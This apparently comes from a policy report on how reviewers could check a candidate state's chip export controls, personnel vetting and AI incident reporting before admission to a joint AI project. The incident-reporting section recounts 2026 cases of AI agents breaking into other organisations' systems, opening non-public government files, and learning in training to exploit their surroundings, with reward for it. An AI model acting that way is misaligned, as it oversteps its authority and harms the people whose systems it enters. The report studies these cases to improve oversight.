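| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

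The first estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk then extended this estimate to 2025.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations. The first adds up alleged diversions from indictments and press reports, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The analysts lower this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raise it to allow for undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second, based on the number of sellers in China and their sales, has a median of about 700,000. The two results overlap,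 which is mildly reassuring. But the second takes its assumptions about sellers largely from CNAS, as ChinaTalk's estimate does, so the three totals in the table are not independent.

The first calculation depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody knows. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had confirmed 150,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. Reviewers would face the same uncertainty if they tried to infer from the candidate's court cases how much smuggling passes through it. But unlike researchers working from public sources, they can try to measure the detection rate.

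### Is there little smuggling, or little looking?

One way to find out is to follow a sample of consignments from beginning to end. Reviewers might draw 40 licences and, for each one, compare the order, the payment, the shipping papers and the installation record. The prosecutions suggest what to look for:

- a buyer with no record in the business it claims to be in;
- payment from a country that appears nowhere in the licence;
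- more servers than the buyer could store or power, as US prosecutors say of the company in the Super Micro case.

If reviewers find several such consignments that the candidate's own officers approved without asking questions, the candidate probably has few prosecutions because it rarely looks for violations. Paper records can also be false. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore proposes that only approved logistics firms carry the chips, using digital waybills that are harder to forge. A candidate with such a system would be much easier to review.

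Partner states' trade figures are a second source. Suppose the candidate's records show 9,000 chips going to three countries, whose customs services recorded only 7,000 arriving. The other 2,000 need an explanation, which may be innocent. Some may have been in transit at the end of the year, and customs categories often lump AI servers together with other computers. Sales figures can be badly misleading. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, yet only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 statistics that Head Topics cites. Wong attributes this to most of the chips sold through Singapore on paper never entering the country. Reviewers should therefore compare shipments, preferably by serial number, rather than invoices.

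The third method is to test how the authorities respond to a tip. With one minister's knowledge, reviewers could arrange a harmless shipment of older chips to a suspicious-looking buyer and have a member's embassy tip off customs. They would record how long customs took to open a file, whether an officer visited the warehouse, and whether that officer had the power to hold the goods. Reviewers could also trace past tips, since partner governments know when they sent them and the candidate's files should record what happened next.

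Reviewers can also send test consignments without giving customs a tip. If customs stopped seven out of ten, the 95% interval for its detection rate would run from about 35% to 93%. If customs also caught two real diversions a year, that rate would suggest a total of between two and six, and 200 would be very unlikely. This estimate assumes that real smugglers hide their goods no better than the reviewers do, which favors the candidate. Word of the test may also get out and make inspectors temporarily more alert, which would raise the measured detection rate.

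### Sixty end-use checks

None of these methods measures how many of the 9,000 re-exported chips are missing from their stated addresses. For that, reviewers need random end-use checks, with the permission of the countries where the chips are supposed to be. Suppose they pick 60 chips at random, visit each one's stated address, and find all but three.

Three failures in a sample of 60 is a rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 14%. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of this size would contain three or more failures only about one time in 40. If it were 14%, three or fewer failures would be about as rare. For the 9,000 chips, the interval means that roughly 90 to 1,250 could be missing. If the missing chips are H100s, 90 could hold three copies of the candidate's 2-terabyte flagship model and 1,250 could hold 50, so members might draw very different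 conclusions from the same sample.

With 600 checks and 30 failures, the range would narrow to about 3% to 7%, but the reviewers would have to make ten times as many visits. As with failed red-team attacks, even 60 checks with no failures would leave a rate of up to about 5% possible, or some 440 missing chips.

How reviewers draw the sample matters as much as its size. They should sample individual chips by serial number, because if they sample consignments with equal probability, they will probably miss one shipment of 3,000 chips among a hundred small ones. They also cannot treat the candidate's own checks as a random sample. A sensible agency visits the buyers it suspects most, so a 5% failure rate in its files may mean a lower rate overall. An agency that visits only well-known companies near the capital will find too few failures.

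Inspectors can also mistakenly record a missing chip as present. If smugglers fool them half the time, three failed checks would suggest that about six chips in the sample are missing. The Super Micro case shows that counting boxes and reading stickers is not enough. Reviewers should arrive at short notice, ask the operator to switch on the server that holds the chip, and read the chip's serial number electronically. A non-working dummy would fail this test immediately.

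### Conditions that governments already set

Governments that control the supply of chips, mainly the United States, already attach security conditions to them. In 2024 the US Commerce Department created a programme for validated data-centre users, which let an operator that passed a security review receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. To qualify, the operator had to describe its customers and its physical and computer security, and agree to visits by American officials. The process was close to a small pre-admission review, but of a company instead of a state.

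The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have gone much further. It divided the world into tiers with different limits on chip imports and added a control on the export of certain model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so it was never tested in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, formally ended it with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The new rule also removed the special authorisation for data-centre users, though National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the general programme for validated users remains.

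The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports identify the buyer, product and quantity. When officials decide on a licence, they consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement. The agency has also threatened import restrictions and further licence requirements against states that tolerate evasion. A candidate that depends on American chips therefore has a strong reason to enforce the controls, whatever the joint project requires.

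The controls now cover rented computing. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other listed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s, which is less than 1% of the fictional candidate's stock. The exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the operator cannot or will not provide this information, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of the forbidden use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Reviewers can ask for the same customer files and compare them with bills and network records. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which would give reviewers there another record to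 compare.

The United States has set separate terms for chip sales to the Gulf states. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Under the 2026 rule, shipments to the Emirates need a licence unless all the companies involved have prior approval. Reviewers of a Gulf candidate should ask to see the full conditions and the reports the companies have filed since. These would be documented evidence, and the American officials who read the reports could say whether they ever sent an inspector.

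*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes turning such conditions into an international agreement. States could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. The plan includes a chip registry, a recorded chain of custody and random audits. A joint project could adopt these three measures on a smaller scale for the chips its members share.

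### Chips that report their location

A chip that reported its own location would spare inspectors many visits. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make chipmakers track advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect any have reached barred users. According to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*, a House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate has included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill. It was still pending on 3 December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that day quoted an advocate who saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures before Congress would pass.

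The bill would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections or statements by companies instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the word "periodic" would allow inspections on a fixed schedule, which gives smugglers time to prepare. The Super Micro allegations support her concern. The department would also have up to a year after passage to impose the requirement. Since the requirement would apply to chips when they are exported or transferred, many of the candidate's installed chips might never come under it.

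The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him privately, though not in writing, that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

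Nvidia has location software for its chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software estimated a chip's position from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, and that customers could choose whether to install it. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology.

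Reviewers could ask the candidate to switch on such software wherever its chips support it, and ask foreign buyers to do the same for re-exported chips. A signal from the wrong country would be a strong reason to investigate, but one from the right country is weaker evidence because another machine could send it using the chip's stolen key. If a chip stops sending signals, a smuggler may have disconnected it, or it may have broken down. The software would therefore be most useful for deciding which chips to inspect in person.

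### The Wassenaar Arrangement's admission test

States already judge one another's export controls when a state applies to join the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states that coordinate their controls on conventional weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Under its founding document, members consider whether the applicant produces or exports arms or industrial equipment, whether it uses the group's control lists as a reference for its own, and whether it follows the main treaties and supplier agreements against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The last criterion is adherence to "fully effective export controls". All members must agree to an admission, so a single member can block an applicant for reasons unrelated to its controls.

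A joint project could use the structure of this test but would need to change two things, starting with the control list. The United States introduced its AI chip controls on its own in 2022, outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Russia, a member, can veto adding them. A candidate could therefore copy the Wassenaar lists word for word and still allow AI chips to be exported without a licence.

The second is the meaning of "fully effective", for which the criteria set no measure. Members of a joint project could agree on one before the first candidate applies. They might require, for example, that customs stop at least seven out of ten test consignments and that reviewers find at least 95% of the re-exported chips in a random sample of 600. The fictional candidate's 57 out of 60 is exactly 95%, but reviewers would have to make another 540 visits to find out whether it met the standard in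 the full sample.

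## Judging the vetting of personnel

Most of a candidate state's safeguards depend on people who could bypass them, such as the administrator who sets the limit on outgoing data. An insider is a person with authorised access who steals, leaks or sabotages. Governments and companies vet people to keep insiders out, checking their past and present circumstances before granting access and at intervals afterwards. Reviewers can learn a good deal about how a candidate vets its people, but much less about whether those people are honest.

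### Who needs vetting

In the fictional candidate, 1,500 people have sensitive access. They include researchers who work with the model weights, technicians who maintain the data centres, and contractors such as guards, cleaners and the suppliers' engineers who service the machines. The outsiders who got into Claude Mythos Preview did so partly through a contractor's access.

Government officials are easier to overlook because the developer does not employ them. If the candidate joins, some of them will receive the project's reports, and so will their assistants and IT staff. Reviewers should ask whether the state also vets ministers, since it may exempt elected politicians.

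An investor with a large stake and a board seat can ask for briefings, press for the appointment of an executive or threaten to withdraw money, even without ever touching the developer's computers. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues mentions foreign ownership, control or influence only as something to check in suppliers. Reviewers can apply the same check to the developer by reading the share register and board minutes and asking which investors have seen unreleased models. This provides documented evidence at best, because one person can hold shares on behalf of another.

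### State clearances and company screening

Reviewers will find two kinds of vetting, often in the same building. Officials and some contractors hold state security clearances, while the developer screens most of its own staff.

The US Department of Energy defines a clearance as "an administrative determination that an individual is eligible" for access to classified information. The holder also needs a work-related reason to see a particular secret. As RAND describes the American process, an applicant first gets a conditional job offer and fills in a questionnaire. Officials make an initial check and may then grant an interim clearance. They next investigate the applicant's background, sometimes with an interview, and an adjudicator decides whether the applicant is eligible.

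The SL5 draft gives a detailed example of company screening. Under it, the developer assigns every post one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, and reviews the assignment each year.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | What the person agrees to | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary company access | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring | Every 18 months |
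| SenL-2 | Deeper than SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 | More often with each level |
| SenL-3 | Deeper than SenL-2 | More intensive | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs | More often with each level |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the person and referees | More intensive | Also to announce travel and obtain a second person's approval for critical operations | More often with each level |
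| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | Interviews, as for SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Also to follow special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving | Every 13 months |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire the US government uses for national security posts. The developer checks the answers against sources a private company may lawfully use. It rescreens people when they move to a more sensitive post or when monitoring reveals a warning sign.

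If a company employs people who hold state clearances, somebody has to monitor them after the state has vetted them. The UK government (2021) set up a scheme called Industry Personnel Security Assurance to check how well companies do this. It is open to firms that supply vetted staff for contracts with the British government, a foreign government or an international institution, so a British developer in a joint project might qualify. A pass under such a scheme would give reviewers documented evidence of how well the company monitors its cleared staff.

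### What reviewers can check

Reviewers would begin with the written criteria, because an officer without them will judge by instinct. The criteria should explain, for example, when a debt counts against someone and who decides in doubtful cases. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on screening at American AI companies, suggests that the companies adapt the US government's guidelines to screen people for their most sensitive posts. Adjudicators using these guidelines weigh foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, among other factors.

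Reviewers should next check how many of the sensitive posts the vetting covers. If the candidate has vetted 1,500 people but its door system has 1,640 active badges for the same buildings, it has to explain the other 140. Some may belong to former staff whose badges nobody cancelled, which would be a finding in itself. Reviewers can make the same comparison with computer accounts and suppliers' staff lists. They should also count the people on provisional access, since a candidate that claims full coverage may have 200 people working while they wait for a decision.

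Refusal rates are ambiguous. An office that refuses 1% of applicants may be lax, or its reputation for strictness may keep unsuitable people from applying. Withdrawals can help reviewers tell which. If the office refused 5 of 500 applicants and another 40 withdrew just before the interview, the interview is probably deterring some people. Honest applicants also withdraw when the process takes too long, so reviewers should check how long each person had waited before withdrawing.

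The time between renewals is easier to judge. Older American clearances were fully reviewed only every five to ten years, according to Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*. If someone falls into debt at a random moment, the next review is on average half an interval away. That is 2.5 to 5 years under the old system and six and a half months under the 13-month cycle for custodians in the SL5 draft. Reviewers can also compare the promised interval with the number of renewals the vetting office completes. With 1,500 people on cycles of 13 to 18 months, the office has to complete at least 1,000 a year. If it completes 300, people are renewed every five years on average.

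A second adjudicator can judge a sample of anonymised files without knowing the first decisions. A high rate of agreement may be weak evidence of a common standard, because two officers who each cleared 95% of applicants at random would still agree on about 90% of the files (0.95² + 0.05²). Reviewers should therefore include extra refused and borderline files in the sample, since officers without a common standard would disagree on these much more often.

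These checks give documented evidence. Reviewers could get tested evidence of how carefully officers read paperwork by slipping invented files into the queue, each with a contradiction such as a job at a company that did not yet exist. If officers caught 12 of 20, the 95% interval for their detection rate would run from about 36% to 81%. This rate would not measure how well they detect foreign agents, because an intelligence service would try to give its agent a file with no contradictions.

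### Privacy law, secret records and lives abroad

Privacy law can restrict both the vetting and the review of it. Most leading American developers have their headquarters in California, where an employer that commissions an outside investigation of an applicant must disclose its nature and scope, get the applicant's written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. In Senate testimony cited by Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, said these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because companies should not show an applicant a counterintelligence assessment. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how far employers can monitor staff in California and Illinois. Reviewers should ask the candidate's lawyers which checks in its policy are lawful.

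Anonymising the files solves only part of this problem. The AI research community is small, so a doctorate, two past employers and a spouse's nationality may be enough to identify someone. If the candidate state deletes these details as well, the second adjudicator has little left to judge. Harack and colleagues note that even the home or workplace of a person in an important role may be a national security concern.

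The candidate state's intelligence service may report only that it has nothing against an applicant. Reviewers then do not know which records it searched or how carefully, so they have to take this part of the vetting on trust.

Staff who have lived in several countries are hard for anyone to vet. If a researcher grew up in one country, studied in a second and worked in a third before moving to the candidate state, most of her records are abroad. The candidate state can ask the three governments for them, but the request may reveal to their intelligence services that she is about to get a sensitive job. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled what should count as equivalent screening for people who are not US citizens, or for offices outside the United States. Members of the joint project could help by searching their own records for applicants who once lived in their countries, if their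 laws allow it.

### What staff might tell reviewers

Reviewers can ask employees whether the vetting works as the candidate describes it. An engineer may mention that a colleague started work months before being vetted. This is a good way to detect ordinary negligence, and Harack and colleagues think that interviews across an organisation can give fairly high certainty when the stakes are low. But when much is at stake, a state can arrange for the people who know of a violation to be loyal or unavailable. It may also refuse broad interviews for fear that staff will reveal other secrets.

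Harack and colleagues also consider a whistleblower scheme, in which a group of people who are certain to know the relevant facts would regularly travel to a neutral facility where they could report violations without fear of reprisal. To protect other secrets, each might give a single yes-or-no answer, and both sides would see only the combined result. The state could still hide violations from the group, fill it with loyalists or threaten members' families. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that such schemes can help in open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in military or secret government projects. The candidate's private developer falls somewhere between these settings, so reviewers should follow up any report of a violation but treat the absence of reports as only weak evidence of compliance.

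More generally, the same study calls it extremely difficult to verify how a state controls its personnel. A government could disclose its background checks in great detail and still use secret loyalty tests and threats to influence the people it checked. Its vetting officers also look for disloyalty to their own state, not to the joint project, so an engineer who would copy the project's weights on his government's orders could pass every check.

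### Three insiders among 1,500

Suppose that 3 of the candidate's 1,500 people are insiders, and that vetting flags 60% of insiders and 2% of everyone else. On average it would flag 1.8 insiders (0.6 × 3) and about 30 honest people (0.02 × 1,497), or about 32 people in all. Only about one in 18 of those flagged would be an insider, but the candidate would have to investigate all 32 or move them to other work.

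Members will worry more about the insiders who pass. The chance that vetting flags all three insiders is 0.6³, or about 22%, so there is a 78% chance that at least one keeps his access. Stricter vetting would help, but it would also flag many honest staff. If it flagged 80% of insiders and 10% of honest staff, it would flag about 152 people, and the chance that at least one insider passed would still be 49%. To cut that chance to 5%, vetting would have to catch more than 98% of insiders.

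Vetting is still worth doing because it lowers the proportion of insiders from one in 500 people before vetting to about one in 1,200 among those who pass.

Reviewers have no good way to measure the 60% on which this calculation depends. The candidate knows how many insiders it has caught but not how many it has missed, and reviewers cannot test the vetting with real spies as they might test customs with trial consignments. They can grade the procedure, and a candidate with clear criteria, full coverage and punctual renewals would earn a solid documented finding. But the claim that its 1,500 people are loyal remains trusted, however good the procedure is.

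### What past cases can add

Court cases give some idea of what vetting misses. Joseph Daniel Schmidt, a US Army intelligence sergeant until 2020, pleaded guilty in June 2025 to attempting to deliver military secrets to China. Intelligence Community News uses his case to argue for continuous checks instead of reviews every few years. But Schmidt reportedly approached Chinese officials after he had left the Army, so more frequent checks on serving staff might not have caught him. Exit procedures address this risk more directly. The SL5 draft adds post-employment restrictions only for custodians of the weights, although ordinary researchers also leave knowing the lab's methods.

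Schmidt's case comes from the military, and reviewers would learn more from insider cases at the candidate's own developer. For each one they could compare the court record with the personnel file and establish:

- what the screening had found before the person got access;
- how much the person could reach alone;
- who noticed, and how long it took.

If colleagues or outsiders noticed most of the cases, the formal vetting caught few of them. Reviewers should distinguish convictions from charges. As with smuggling, a lack of cases may only mean poor detection.

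The American security standard that the SL5 draft builds on mentions compelling evidence that open disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime. Reviewers can ask whether the personnel department passes such warnings to the security team. They can also read a few files to see whether anyone acted on the warnings.

### Can a company keep out a state's agents?

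Thiergart and colleagues call their five levels the strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearances, but leave open whether this is good enough for SL5. The SL5 Task Force's later *Personnel Screening* describes two routes that the task force is developing for the most sensitive posts. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and decides. The task force expects this to give the strongest assurance, but it may need new legal powers. The other is the five-level system, which a company can introduce without the government's help.

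A company can start vetting sooner than the state, and it sees how its staff behave every day. But it cannot search intelligence records, and calling an agent's referees may well not expose his cover story. State vetting also has failures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require cleared staff only at the highest of their five security levels for protecting research secrets. They consider planted employees hard to detect and call clearances a more direct but still imperfect defence.

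A candidate state can offer its developer the partnership that a company cannot arrange alone. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists help with vetting among the ways agencies may support AI companies. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would ease the difficulty with California law, but reviewers would find only the recommendation in the developer's file. They could still ask how often the government advised against someone last year, and whether the developer followed the advice.

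Members that distrust the candidate's government may prefer company screening. A government that vets the developer's staff also gains influence over who works there.

### Screening by nationality

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

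One argument for such rules is that a state can put pressure on its citizens abroad through relatives at home. Another is that a reviewer can check a passport more easily than a person's loyalties. Just Security objects that the rules exclude many of the people who build the best models, citing an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of these researchers are presumably American citizens, so a ban on foreign nationals would exclude fewer than 70%. But another survey in the article found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, and these people could go to work for a rival.

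Just Security favors judging people by their contacts and conduct rather than their nationality. American arms-export rules already allow this in some cases, with the employer looking at regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. These checks can also apply to citizens, which is an advantage because a nationality rule would probably not have stopped Schmidt. But an employer learns about many contacts only if the employee reports them, which a spy would not do.

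In a joint project, a ban on all foreigners would also keep out the other members' researchers. Members would do better to agree on which foreign ties matter. Reviewers could then check whether the candidate screens all staff for these ties, including its own citizens. Reviewers should not mark a candidate down simply for employing foreigners.

### Limiting what one person can take

Harack and colleagues suggest that verification effort may be better spent on digital systems than on people, because it is extremely difficult to account for everyone who could know a fact. By the same reasoning, a candidate can arrange its systems so that a single insider can do little harm. The table shows the chance that the three insiders from the example could copy the weights, assuming they are spread at random among the 1,500 people.

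| Who can copy the weights | Without vetting | With vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 1,500, alone | 100% | 78% |
| Any of 40 custodians, alone | 8% | 3% |
| Only two of the 40 custodians together | 0.2% | 0.03% |

In this example, cutting the number of people with access from 1,500 to 40 reduces insider risk far more than vetting all 1,500 does. The two-person rule reduces it further, because two insiders would both have to be custodians.

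Assuming that insiders are spread at random understates the risk, since a foreign service would aim for the custodians' posts. If one of the three insiders already has such a post, the chance that at least one of the other two does too is still only about 5%. But that insider may not need another if his honest partner approves requests without reading them. Reviewers can test this by having one custodian submit a request that the other should refuse.

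Compartments serve the same purpose for research methods. In the scheme of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, compartments at the fourth level and above should confine even a planted agent to one area of research. The fourth level also includes compulsory holidays and rotation of duties, because irregularities may surface when the usual operator is away. Reviewers can check leave records for administrators who have not taken two weeks off in years.

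The developer's own AI tools can undo these compartments. A coding assistant with access to all the code might show a researcher material from a project she isn't allowed to see. Reviewers who log in as an engineer to test the compartments should therefore also test whether they can get restricted material through the assistant.

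## Checking whether incidents are reported

A developer with good defences and well-vetted staff will still have incidents, and the other members of a joint project need to hear about them quickly. They will mainly want to know about thefts, intrusions into the developer's network, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers on their own) acting outside their authority. A member that gets a warning can fix the same flaw in its own systems or stop sending research to the developer that was attacked.

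A delay of a few days in warning other members can matter a great deal. An attacker who starts copying the shared 2-terabyte model from each of two members on the same day, at 10 megabits a second, needs 18.5 days to finish. If the first member notices at once but takes three days to warn the second, the attacker already has 16% of the second member's copy. That share rises to 27% after five days and 81% after fifteen. If the warning takes a month, the attacker already has the whole model.

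As with export controls, a strict law proves little by itself, so reviewers should check separately whether the law requires developers to report incidents, whether the reporting channel works, and whether developers actually report. Reviewers can document the legal duty in an afternoon by reading the statute, and they can test the channel by using it. Actual reporting is much harder to establish, because it depends on what the developer did about incidents that reviewers may never have heard of.

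### What the law makes a developer report

The most detailed rules are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. The code is voluntary, but following it is a way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

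The text of California's law, SB 53, is in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) sets out the reporting rules for New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, which standardises how to describe an incident but doesn't require anyone to report one.

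| Framework | What to report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | The same | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Deaths | The same | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; certain breaches of fundamental rights | The same | 15 days |
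| SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic damage | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | The same kinds of incident as SB 53 | An office in New York's financial services department | 72 hours |
| OECD framework | No duty; a common format for describing incidents | Whoever adopts it decides | None |

Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer then has to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

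The definition of a reportable incident matters more to a joint project than the reporting deadline. If a thief copied the fictional candidate's flagship model and nobody was hurt, the developer would have five days to report it under the EU code. Under SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the developer would normally not have to report it, because theft of weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours therefore doesn't mean its law would serve members better than the EU code.

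An earlier version of New York's act, published by the New York State Senate and since repealed, defined incidents more broadly. It covered theft or escape of the weights, unauthorised use of a model, critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. The incident also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A joint project could borrow this list but drop the evidence requirement, since the developer would judge whether it was met.

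None of these rules gives the other members a right to the information. California's officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, and New York's may send one to other governmental bodies. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests. A candidate with a similar law could comply with it fully without telling the other members anything, so the admission agreement needs to include a duty to report incidents to them. Reviewers should check whether the candidate's secrecy laws would let it fulfill that duty.

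Reviewers should also compare what each set of rules requires a report to contain. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Follow-up is optional. Under the EU code, the first report covers the chain of events, the harm and the developer's response. The developer then updates it at least every four weeks and sends a final report, with an analysis of the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. Other members would need that analysis to check whether they have the same weakness.

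### How long the news took in 2026

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Hugging Face disclosed the attack in a blog post on 16 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). OpenAI did not find out that its own agents had probably been responsible until 20 July, four days after that disclosure, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

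The incident also fell outside California's law. Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency services office told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI also considers that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to disclose the attack, and that any report would have had to contain only "the scantest of information". Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

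Two other cases took longer to come out. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test in May, and public confirmation came in September.

These delays are longer than any deadline in the table, but they do not prove that a company reported late, because the deadlines run from discovery. The EU code's deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and New York's from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer that takes 80 days to notice an incident and reports it four days later has met the EU's five-day deadline. A company may also have told the authorities privately long before it announced the incident publicly.

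For every incident in the candidate's log, reviewers should ask for three dates: when it happened, when somebody noticed it, and when the authorities learned of it. A long delay before discovery suggests poor monitoring, while a long delay between discovery and reporting suggests reluctance or a slow approval process. Reviewers should check the discovery date against chat messages and support tickets, because a developer that reported late has a reason to record a later discovery date.

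Warning signs can also appear before anything happens that a law would call an incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their approved tools failed. Some were rewarded for it. Members would want to hear about such behaviour while it is still confined to a training run. The EU code partly meets this need by including patterns of near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not, in the information to report.

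### What an empty log shows

A candidate's empty incident log may mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed an incident, that somebody noticed one and kept quiet, or that the developer defines incidents so narrowly that almost nothing qualifies. Even a log kept honestly would not include an intruder who copied the weights without leaving a trace.

The more often an honest developer would have something to record, the more suspicious reviewers should be of an empty log. Suppose the log is meant to include near misses, and an honest developer of the candidate's size would average three entries a year. If incidents occur independently, that developer's log would be empty in about 5% of years (e⁻³). If reviewers initially thought the candidate equally likely to be honest or to never record incidents, an empty log for one year should make them about 95% sure that it never records them.

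Suppose the log covers only incidents that cause death or injury, and an honest developer averages one every five years. Its log would be empty in about 82% of years (e⁻⁰·²), and there is about a 55% chance that it would stay empty for three years (e⁻⁰·⁶). Reviewers would learn almost nothing from an empty log, so they should ask for the log with the lowest threshold, including false alarms and minor rule breaches.

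Reviewers can also check the incident log against the underlying records. The EU code warns that information about an incident is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten before the company realises what happened. It calls for developers to keep the relevant records for at least five years. Reviewers might pick ten dates at random from the past year and ask for every security alert and support ticket from those days. If a ticket describes an agent that used someone else's password and the log has no entry for it, reviewers should ask who left it out and why.

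### Estimating what is missing from the log

Reviewers can draw up their own list of incidents at the candidate's developer before they see the developer's log. They might use court files, press reports, warnings from security researchers and the records of companies that an agent or intruder reached through the developer. Members' intelligence services may know of other incidents, although Baker and colleagues point out that intelligence is harder for third parties to verify. A member may also refuse to share what it knows.

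Suppose the log has 20 incidents, the reviewers' list has 12, and 8 are on both. The log therefore contains 8 of the 12 incidents that reviewers learned of elsewhere, or two thirds. If it also contains two thirds of all incidents, the total is

20 × 12 / 8 = 30

About ten incidents, a third of the total, went unlogged. Reviewers know of four of them, and the other six or so are in neither the log nor the reviewers' own list. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake from the number of marked fish that turn up in a second catch.

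Twelve incidents are a small sample, so the 95% interval for the share that the developer logs is wide, from about 35% to 90%. That range would put the total between the 24 incidents already known and about 57. Reviewers also have to match entries correctly. If the developer logs one break-in as three events, the estimate will be off even if nobody has hidden anything.

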